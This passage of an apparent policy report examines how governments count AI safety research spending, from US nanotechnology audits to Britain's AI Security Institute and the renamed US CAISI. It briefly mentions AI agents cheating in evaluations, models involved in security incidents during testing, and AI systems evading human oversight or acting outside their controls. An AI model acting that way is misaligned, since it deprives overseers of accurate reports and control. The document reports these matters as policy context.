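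The published numbers give some support to the claim that officials counted only parts of projects. The list of measurement projects included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, whose annual funding Maynard's team estimated at $28.6 million. Officials counted only $26.6 million for all measurement projects, so they cannot have included the laboratory's whole budget. But outsiders could not check which parts they had counted, because the government published no dollar figures for individual projects. Environmental Defense Fund (2008) called this "maddening", since officials must have had those figures to calculate the total.

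### The rival totals in Congress

Officials used their figures to defend the existing system, in which each agency controlled its own money. In *Testimony to the House Subcommittee on Research and Science Education*, given in October, Teague (2007) said that the United States led every other country in safety research "by a wide margin", with nearly $180 million over four years. He gave both the $37.7 million for 2006 and a preliminary version of the larger total. He also opposed proposals for a central office with its own safety research budget, warning that agencies might cut their own work if they thought somebody else was responsible.

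Six months later Maynard told the House committee that the United States had spent $13 million on highly relevant research in 2006 and European countries $24 million, which reversed the international ranking. He asked Congress to reserve at least 10% of the nanotechnology research budget for safety, including $50 million a year for the most urgent questions. Ten percent of 2006 spending would have been $130 million, ten times the $13 million he had counted.

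His comparison with Europe was weaker than it sounded, because the $13 million came from a government list that he considered incomplete. His team's fuller inventory put American spending at $20.4 million, not far below Europe's $23.6 million. Both sides had several totals to choose from and led with one that suited their argument.

In June 2008 the House voted 407 to 6 for a bill to strengthen safety research (House Committee on Science and Technology, *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen Nanotechnology Safety Research*, 2008). The committee's chairman, Bart Gordon, said that the government still lacked an adequately funded programme. *Bill to Reauthorize NNI Introduced in Senate* (Bergeson, 2008) describes a Senate version that would have required an advisory panel to recommend how much to spend on safety. Neither bill had become law by February 2009, when the Congressional Research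 Service (2009) listed a new House version.

The lopsided vote suggests that safety research was popular, but it is weak evidence that the low count persuaded anyone. Physics Today reported in 2006 that business groups were pressing for the research because they wanted to limit their liability and avoid a public backlash, and an Intel executive praised Maynard's report.

### The 2012 audit and what changed

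GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) re-examined the safety category. Agencies had reported that safety spending rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, or about 5% of that year's $1.9 billion in nanotechnology research. The auditors reviewed 236 projects from 2010 at seven agencies. They could not tell whether 43 of them, again 18%, were mainly intended to study risks, and those projects accounted for $15.5 million.

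NSF had funded 20 of the 43 projects. Its officials told GAO that they reported projects with "some relevance" to safety, although the definition required safety to be the primary purpose. The Food and Drug Administration counted all its regulatory research on nanotechnology, saying this matched its mission, which includes checking whether drugs work. The National Institutes of Health searched for its projects by keyword and missed one because its description contained none of the keywords. Some agencies reported the amount they were authorized to spend, while others reported the amount they had committed.

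Even so, most of the increase was probably real. At the five agencies in both audits, the spending that GAO accepted as safety research rose from $30.5 million to about $72 million. Excluding temporary stimulus money at the National Institutes of Health, it still roughly doubled before adjusting for inflation. Relabelling could explain a rise that large only if the auditors missed a great deal of it.

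The effect of the dispute over the count on funding is less clear. The administration had requested $58.6 million for 2008 before GAO published its first audit, so the audit did not start the increase. Maynard's criticism came earlier and may have contributed. The largest increases went to the National Institutes of Health and the Environmental Protection Agency, two of the agencies he had wanted to do more. But companies were also asking for the research, and more products were reaching the market. The safety share in 2010 was 5%, half of what Maynard had asked for.

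The audits did little to change the reporting rules. GAO found that agencies still had no new guidance in February 2012, and it eventually closed its 2008 recommendation as "not implemented". In 2012 GAO also recommended measurable targets and an estimate of the cost of the necessary research. It closed those recommendations the same way after an official said in June 2016 that the initiative had nothing beyond its existing plans and budget tables. Reporting had improved more before the first audit came out, when officials created the separate category and published their first detailed list of projects.

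### What carries over to AI

The distinction between studying a technology's risks and using the technology against other risks applies to AI. Research on whether attackers can deceive an AI system is about AI's risks, whereas the cybersecurity institute in the White House's 2023 announcement mostly used AI against other risks. The distinction is also relevant to Britain's 2026 security package.

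Safety research can be harder to separate from other research in AI, because researchers who use one AI model to supervise another are doing both at once. Nanotechnology had similar cases. The health department told GAO that regulators judge a drug's safety and effectiveness in relation to each other, so research on either can inform their decision.

AI safety has no central reporting category, so an auditor would not have the written definition that GAO started with, or its list of projects that agencies had already described as safety research. A category would make an audit possible but would not by itself make the figures accurate. Nanotechnology had one, and the auditors questioned the same share of projects in 2010 as in 2006.

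The nanotechnology case is less useful for judging whether a narrow definition pushes people out. Agencies reported education and ethical, legal and social research, which came to $35.7 million in 2006, separately from safety. If they had kept everything under "societal dimensions", they could have announced $73.4 million. Because they had already split the heading, critics could attack the safety total without attacking ethics research. GAO questioned how agencies had classified the water filters and soil treatments, but did not suggest that they stop funding them. In AI, however, anyone who narrows a broad count takes the safety label away from researchers who study present harms.

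## Britain's claim to lead the world in AI safety funding, and its later narrowing to security

British ministers stopped applying the safety label to research on present harms in February 2025, when they renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Less than two years earlier, the previous government had applied the label even to a fund it had announced mainly as a way to help Britain build and adopt AI.

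### One £100 million fund, two descriptions

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023. A foundation model is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of varied data so that it can do many tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", which would create opportunities for British innovators. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They wanted "sovereign" national capability in the technology, and predicted higher productivity, faster medical diagnoses and less routine work for teachers.

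The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the taskforce would prioritise making AI systems safe and reliable so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to adopt them. But ministers did not say how much of the £100 million would pay for safety research.

Seven weeks later, on 12 June, Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that with the £100 million Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He listed the taskforce under "cutting edge safety research" and did not mention its role in procurement. He showed some restraint, because he did not count the £900 million for computing from the March Budget as safety funding. He mentioned it separately, in a passage about using AI to improve people's lives.

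Sunak made a stronger claim on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he described the £100 million as "already invested" and said Britain was ahead of any other "country", whereas in June he had said "government". A comparison between countries could include money from companies and charities, which would be much harder to check. "Invested" probably meant set aside, since the taskforce had been building its team for only about four months. Later in the speech he announced another £100 million, unrelated to the taskforce, for using AI to find medical treatments.

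Sunak and his ministers did not say on any of these occasions what period the taskforce's £100 million covered, how much of it had been paid out, or how much was for safety rather than other work. The actual safety spending behind the claim is therefore unknown.

Whether Britain led depends on what one counts abroad, and Sunak's comparison worked best if British spending was counted broadly and other countries' spending narrowly. The £100 million was worth roughly $125 million at the time. NSF alone was probably spending $80–120 million a year on research mainly about trustworthy AI, if the Federation of American Scientists' percentages hold for the whole agency. The United States was therefore probably ahead on a broad count if the taskforce's money had to last two years or more. Britain could easily have led if one counts only programmes set up specifically for safety, because NSF's Safe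 Learning-Enabled Systems offered only $10 million a year.

Sunak's claim may also have become more accurate after he made it. Officials started building a team to evaluate the risks of frontier models in about July 2023, after his June speech. By November the government was calling the group the Frontier AI Taskforce and describing it as the first team inside a G7 government able to do this work. The group's work seems to have moved towards that description, but it is unclear how much of the money moved with it.

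Sunak used the £100 million figure politically. In June he cited it immediately before announcing that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models. In October he said that Britain was doing "far more than other countries to keep you safe", and cited the spending as one reason. The access was probably more useful to Britain than its ranking in safety funding, because testers cannot examine an unreleased model without it. Nothing in the speeches suggests that the companies agreed to give access because of the size of the fund.

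### A remit from bias to loss of control

The taskforce became AISI on 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit. Ministers asked the institute to test new types of frontier AI before and after release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* defined the risks the institute would explore as ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Its technical work would include tools for analysing training data for bias.

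AISI's remit covered many kinds of harm, but mainly in the most advanced models. A council's software for detecting benefit fraud, for example, might discriminate against claimants, but if it contained no frontier AI, the institute's main testing work would not obviously have covered it. Researchers on bias therefore had less of a place in AISI than the list of risks suggested, even before the institute was renamed.

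Officials published a long list of endorsements with the launch announcement, from governments, AI companies, universities, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and technology trade groups. None came from a civil rights or digital rights organisation. Ministers chose whom to quote, and some civil society leaders attended the summit, so the list is imperfect evidence of who supported the institute. Still, if the government had wanted a broad definition to win over people campaigning about AI's present harms, the launch was an obvious occasion to show that it had their support.

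Sunak also promised to invest in safe AI development for the rest of the decade, but did not give a sum. The institute continued under the Labour government that took office in 2024, which later gave it a budget running to 2029/30.

AISI's clearest spending on harms to society was an £8.5 million programme of "systemic safety" grants. Systemic safety concerns the systems in which people use AI, such as hospitals, banks and energy networks, as well as the models themselves. Ministers announced the money at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and invited applications that October. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the topics included deepfakes, misinformation, cyber-attacks and unexpected failures of AI systems, for example in finance.

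The first phase offered £4 million, enough for about 20 projects at the maximum of £200,000 each. The other £4.5 million was to follow "in due course". Two research funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, were partners in the scheme.

A broad count would include all these grants, while a narrow count would include only those on frontier risks. A cyber-attack using a frontier model would qualify, but many deepfakes can be made without one. Ministers did not name bias or discrimination among the topics. The £8.5 million was about 13% of a single year of AISI's later budget. Even under its original name and remit, the institute spent a modest share of its money on harms to society, although they were prominent in its mission.

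Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, justified the grants much as Donelan had justified the taskforce. He said he wanted to speed up the adoption of AI and that safety research would build the necessary public trust. AISI planned to make the first awards in February 2025, the month Kyle renamed the institute.

### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. He said that the change matched what the public expected of the institute,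 though he cited no survey. He also argued that Britain could not benefit from AI's opportunities without reducing its risks.

Kyle told Onwurah that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Two other efforts in his department would deal with those issues. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported combined technical and social approaches to reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance was meant to ensure that the economy adopted AI safely and responsibly.

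His reference to freedom of speech is puzzling because the 2023 remit mentioned misinformation, not speech. The most likely explanation is that he wanted to avoid the accusation that a government body testing AI for misinformation was deciding what people could say.

Kyle did not say clearly whether anything was changing. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) said that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 launch, when ministers listed bias first among the risks to explore, but it may still be a fair description of what the staff did. If they had spent almost nothing on bias, the renaming brought the official description into line with the work, and few researchers lost money. The statement was misleading,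 and somebody did lose money, if there had been a substantial programme on bias. A breakdown of AISI's spending by topic before 2025 would show how much went to bias, but Kyle did not provide one.

Kyle's narrower focus on security still included the risk of losing control of AI. Both the letter and the statement refer to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle cited its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but Britain must not ignore them.

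The new remit does not match a narrow count exactly, either. Kyle dropped one present harm, discrimination, but gave more attention to others that fitted the idea of security. He created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which criminals can commit with fairly ordinary AI tools. An analyst who counts AISI's whole budget after February 2025 as frontier-risk spending will therefore still overstate that spending, though the work wrongly included will be different.

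#### Two different objections

Critics' objections to the change reflected their own fields. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI and society, was concerned that officials had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government risked neglecting a range of harms it had promised to tackle through AISI, and that he could not tell whether it still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

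Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". That same week, Britain and the United States had refused to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris, which made the renaming look like part of a wider retreat. The British government said it had refused because the agreement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

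Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was worried about defence and did not mention bias. She took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. She argued that frontier models have security weaknesses and that attackers can extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these problems, but feared that officials would test the models superficially in the name of security and approve them too early. She wanted evaluation kept independent of partnerships with industry.

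Birtwistle thought that AISI would examine too few harms, while Khlaaf thought that it might not be strict enough about the harms it still examined. Restoring bias to the remit would address Birtwistle's concern without making weapons testing more rigorous, and more rigorous testing could address Khlaaf's even if AISI ignored discrimination.

Neither of them objected to a cut in funding, and Kyle had not announced one. The only certain loss for bias researchers was their formal place in the government's best-known AI testing body. Kyle was not attacking their subject, and he said his department would continue to work on it elsewhere. That makes Britain a better test than a country where ministers are hostile to fairness research, and the British case gives some support to the claim that narrowing the definition pushes people out, at least out of an institution.

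Whether they also lost money depends partly on the funding of the two programmes that Kyle named in his answer to Birtwistle. His answer showed that work on bias existed, but he gave no budget for either programme and did not say what his department would spend on bias. The department's research plan, published in October 2025, has a line for AISI but none for the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance. The plan leaves out about £3 billion of the department's research budget, and money for these programmes could be in that remainder or inside a larger funding body's allocation.

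### A flat budget with a large headline

The multi-year budget that ministers settled four months after the renaming is the first place to look for evidence of whether a security focus made AISI easier to fund. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that AISI would receive £240 million, as part of £2 billion for the government's plan to expand the use of AI. The £2 billion also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support "national AI champions". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up that unit in November 2025.

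DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures on 30 October, listing £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The £240 million is the total for those four years. According to a footnote, the funding is to "maintain current operations". The department warned that its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending.

AISI's budget therefore fell by 9%, before inflation, after its first year under the new name. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26. Of the nine organisations and programmes in the department's table, only AISI and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes end the period with less than they had in 2025/26, and most of the others grow. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, more than doubles, from £184 million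 to £400 million.

The accompanying press release, DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, would have given readers a different impression. Officials listed the £240 million as part of the "boost", although almost all of the £55 billion was the continuing cost of running research bodies. They did say that the money came from the June settlement, but anyone who added the June and October announcements together would have counted AISI's budget twice.

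#### The Alignment Project

AISI found other money for the work most clearly concerned with frontier risk. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund with public and private backers. The fund later grew from about £15 million to £27 million, and OpenAI provided nearly half of the increase.

The AI Security Institute received over 800 applications to the fund, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and awarded 60 grants. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, to develop an AI system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. Economists at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems, and physicists and computer scientists at Stanford want to make the results of AI training easier to predict.

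All this fits a narrow count, and AISI started it five months after the renaming. The security label clearly did not stop the institute from funding research on how to keep AI under human control, though it is less clear that the label helped. The private backers may have liked the fund's specific purpose, but several, including Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, had endorsed AISI in 2023, when its remit was broad. Amazon had also shared the cost of NSF's fairness programme, so corporate funding does not require a focus on frontier risk.

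Adding the £27 million to AISI's budget could count some of the money twice. Its backers include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, and the department's table lists both separately. OpenAI also contributed to the grants, which is relevant to Khlaaf's concern about independence because AISI tests OpenAI's models. The grants support outside researchers rather than those tests, which reduces the conflict of interest but may not remove it.

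### The £415 million headed "AI Security"

The increase came 20 months after the renaming. On 24 October 2026, ahead of the Budget, the new Chancellor, John Healey, announced an "additional" £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists it as one of four investments under the heading "AI Security". They add up to £415 million, though the Treasury did not give that total. The table splits the biosecurity investment into its two parts.

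| Investment | £ million | Purpose | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Test AI systems, study their risks and develop technical standards | Mostly yes |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Use AI to detect and monitor biological threats | Disputable |
| Other biosecurity work | 65 | Strengthen biological surveillance and develop medical countermeasures | Mostly no |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | Disputable |
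| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences | Disputable |

AISI's share of the £415 million is 29%. Most of the rest pays for using AI against other threats. American auditors drew the same distinction in nanotechnology when they removed water filters and soil treatments from the government's safety total, but it is harder to apply here. If frontier AI helps criminals find software flaws, a centre that finds the flaws first reduces the harm from misuse of AI, but it also protects against attackers who use no AI. Similarly, a laboratory that detects new pathogens can reduce the harm from misuse of AI, but it would be just as useful in a natural outbreak. Counting the full £415 million as AI safety spending treats all these benefits as protection from AI.

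The total also depends on whether private support is counted. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than the £165 million of public money for the whole biosecurity initiative. Credits cannot pay for buildings or laboratory staff, so a pound of credits is worth less to the laboratory than a pound of public money.

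Healey added more in the Budget on 28 October. The largest new item in a narrow count was £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems acting outside their intended controls. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported this as part of a package of more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms", which also included money for investing in British AI companies. Two days earlier, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) had described the plans as a package of more than £600 million for AI in general, with £18 million for a chip design academy and £30 million for local partnerships. A narrow count that includes the new unit and all of AISI's new money comes to £160 million.

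The period covered by AISI's £120 million matters as much as the amount, but HM Treasury did not give one in its announcement, as it did for other items such as £10 million a year for understanding how AI will change jobs. The table shows how large the increase would be under three assumptions, if the money is added to the £60 million a year that AISI already had.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's yearly budget | Increase |
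|---|---|---|---|
| The four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million | 50% |
| The three years from 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million | 67% |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million | 100% |

Even the slowest of these schedules would raise AISI's planned funding for the four years to 2029/30 from £240 million to £360 million, a large change from a budget meant to maintain current operations.

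Research on bias does not appear under the "AI Security" heading. The government still addressed present harms, but its most visible measures against them were laws. Narayan (2026) said in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that the government's responsibility began with protecting people from new social harms. He cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a ban on social media for children under 16. Spending totals, whether broad or narrow, miss such measures because a ban can protect people without a research budget. Neither ban addresses the biased automated decisions that had worried Birtwistle.

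### Why the increase came in 2026

The timing suggests that narrowing AISI's remit to security did not bring in its funding. Kyle narrowed the remit in February 2025, and in the next budget settlement AISI received slightly less each year than it already had.

Concern about AI safety had also grown in the months before October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the new funding to this concern. Narayan said the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" in recent weeks from AI companies and their employees, and that the government took such warnings extremely seriously.

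Officials gave similar reasons when they announced new defences on the day of his speech. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) argued that failures and malicious use could become far more serious as AI systems grew more powerful and acted on their own. Officials were considering stronger legal protection for essential services, including against AI systems that evade human oversight. They also wanted a way to report near misses and a plan for incidents involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

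Two pilots with frontier AI had helped officials find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, which is probably part of the reason so much of the package went to using AI for defence. The pilots also give some support to Khlaaf's warning that security work would encourage the government to adopt the models it was supposed to scrutinise. Stan noted that the Treasury had not said how far the new cyber tools would act without human oversight.

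In the week before the Treasury's announcement, flaws known as PHP2Shell forced government websites across Europe offline. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the incident a "stark reminder" of the weaknesses that AI exposes. It made the cyber funding look timely, but officials are unlikely to have designed the £130 million programme in the few days between the incident and the announcement.

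Politics may have mattered too. This was Healey's first Budget, and the Prime Minister had let Narayan, the AI minister, attend cabinet, which put Narayan in a better position to ask for money. The sources for this period do not show how the Treasury reached its decision, so it is unclear how much the incidents, the new capabilities and the new ministers each contributed. But ministers mentioned all these dangers in public, and none of them justified the money by pointing to how little Britain was spending on frontier risk.

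It is more plausible that the narrower remit made the increase easier to secure. By 2026 AISI was already a security body with partners in defence, policing and intelligence, so the Treasury could easily put it in the same package as cyber and biological defence. An institute known for its work on bias might have been a less natural fit, and might have had to share the increase among more subjects. Testing this would require a similar institute that kept its broad remit through the same events. The American institute doesn't qualify because it too dropped the word "safety" from its name, in June 2025. The old remit would certainly not have prevented the increase, because the Treasury gave AISI the £120 million largely to test new AI systems, which was the first task Sunak's government had set for it in 2023.

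## The US AI Safety Institute and its consortium lose the word "safety"

When British ministers replaced "safety" with "security", they said that research on losing control of AI would continue. American officials were less explicit. Between March 2025 and May 2026, they removed "safety" from a research agreement and from the names of an institute and a consortium, while much of the work on severe risks continued under other names.

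The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute and its consortium in late 2023 and placed both at NIST. The institute tested models and wrote guidance. The consortium, which grew to more than 280 organisations, was meant to help develop ways of measuring AI systems. Its founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), combined a broad definition of safety with an emphasis on frontier AI. Applicants could offer expertise in any of 17 areas, including AI safety, responsible AI, fairness and interpretability.

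Members were to contribute staff, data and models under a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The notice offered them no grants, so NIST could change what the consortium worked on without changing any grant spending total.

### New terms for outside researchers

The institute's survival was in doubt before it was renamed. In February 2025, news organisations reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, starting with those still on probation. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were on probation.

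Groups with different ideas of safety defended the institute. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said closing the institute would undermine efforts to make AI tools safe and effective. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Both objected to the loss of staff and expertise, and the name was not yet an issue.

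NIST changed the consortium's agreement in March. WIRED broke the story, which EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also deleted the task of developing tools to authenticate content, track its origin and label text, images, audio or video made by AI. In their place, NIST asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

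The new language reflected Republican policy on AI. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "radical left-wing ideas", and to support AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", as The National reported. President Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office.

Trump later spelled out what he meant by ideological bias. In July 2025 he signed an order barring agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias. Its definition of that bias included diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". Michigan Public (2025) reported his promise that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". Researchers on AI fairness usually study whether a system treats groups of people differently, for example by rejecting qualified women for a job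 more often than qualified men. Trump was referring to the political views a chatbot expresses. Someone searching grant texts for "bias" or "fairness" could count both as the same kind of research.

*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, and that it raised questions about how politics might shape the evaluation of powerful AI systems. Those questions apply to frontier risk as well as fairness, because NIST had deleted "AI safety" from the agreement along with the other two terms.

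### The institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said CAISI would ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

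CAISI's list of tasks is clearer. Its staff would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test models for capabilities that could threaten national security. They would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are central to a narrow definition of AI safety spending. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also reported that testing and guidance would continue.

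Other tasks have little to do with safety under any definition. Lutnick asked CAISI to assess international competition in AI and to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its budget therefore covers some trade policy as well as work on frontier risk.

Lutnick did not mention loss of control. The word "demonstrable" could exclude it, since nobody has yet seen the worst cases happen. CAISI's staff have nevertheless worked on closely related problems, writing about AI agents that cheat in evaluations and publishing practices for handling incidents during model training and testing. In late 2026 NIST was also asking for comments on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", which usually means how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon.

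The evaluations NIST publicised suggest that its targets changed after the renaming. The old institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model before its release. CAISI later published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. It also kept working with American developers, so the change may partly reflect what officials chose to publish.

Reactions depended on what people had wanted from the institute. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation had called the cuts reported in February "a gift to China". The group now welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. An advocate for fairness research would have had less reason to welcome the change, because none of CAISI's tasks mentions discrimination.

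Federal interest in testing frontier models grew in the following year. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that required agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI. It asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Such access had been one of the old institute's main tools, and the administration now justified it mainly as a defence against cyber-attacks.

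### The Action Plan and the consortium

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House treated present harms and frontier risk very differently. It told NIST to revise its risk management framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as quoted in Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. That framework contains NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The White House also called for a government research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, all of which could appear in a narrow count.

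The administration argued that it was removing ideology from AI and letting American companies compete, while its critics thought it was imposing its own ideology. Brookings compared the policy to censorship. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the plan targeted measures against racial and gender bias, a problem developers had been struggling with for more than a decade.

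The plan also gave the consortium a new purpose. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and said the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption while continuing some of its earlier work. In the legal notice, NIST (2026) cited the Action Plan and Trump's January 2025 order on American leadership in AI as grounds for the change. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST announced that they must sign an amendment accepting the new terms.

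The table compares the 2023 founding notice with the wording officials used for CAISI and the consortium in 2025 and 2026.

| Work | Wording in 2023 | Later wording | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for misuse | Capabilities that could cause harm | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Stayed, with more specific language |
| Attacking models to find their weaknesses | Red teaming | Security vulnerabilities | Probably stayed under another name |
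| Finding out how models reach their outputs | Explainability and interpretability | Explainability and interpretability | Stayed |
| Preventing discrimination | AI fairness | None | Left the list of expertise |
| Identifying synthetic content | Tools for authenticating digital content | None | Left the agreement |
| Studying how people and AI work together | Human-AI teaming and interaction | None | Left the list of expertise |

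In its current call for members, NIST lists 11 areas of expertise. It has dropped seven of the original 17 and added one, on security vulnerabilities. The term "trustworthy AI", which NIST itself had popularised, no longer appears. "Ideological bias", which NIST had added as a priority in March 2025, is also missing, at least from the part of the agreement published in the call.

Some present harms remained in the work of the programme's six task groups. Two groups draft testing standards and templates for documenting AI systems. Another two work on evaluation methods and on assessing AI's risks and impacts. A fifth, run with the intelligence agencies' research body, IARPA, has "Bias Effects" in its name. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. Misinformation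 was to be removed from the general risk framework, but research on it was still acceptable when it served the intelligence agencies.

NIST said it was "restarting" the sixth group, which covers chemical and biological security, so even work the administration favoured had stopped for a time.

It is hard to know how much the new wording changed in practice, because FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. As with bias research at Britain's institute, work on fairness and synthetic content may have lost little more than official recognition. Related research could also have continued in other AI programmes at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Although the wording is good evidence of what officials wanted outside partners to work on, it reveals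 little about how many people stopped working on anything.

#### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

Officials soon changed the names again. On 29 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost the same as Lutnick's from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

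Trump said in December that the new term, "superintelligence", was "much more accurate". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, pointed out that some agencies still used "AI" and that superintelligence typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The change makes keyword counts less reliable. A search for "artificial intelligence" will miss some new federal documents. A search for "superintelligence" was once a reasonable way to find research on the most extreme risks, but may now also return projects unrelated to those risks, such as work on crop yields.

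### AI Forge, a research programme without the label

The research programme in the Action Plan became AI Forge, which NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, launched on 1 June 2026 with CAISI's help. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes 15 research challenges for universities, drawn up with AI companies and defence and intelligence officials. The challenges cover interpretability, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) and control (keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set and correcting them when they go wrong).

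The word "safety" does not appear in that announcement or on NSF's *AI Forge* page. Both agencies describe the aim as AI that is reliable, predictable, understandable and secure.

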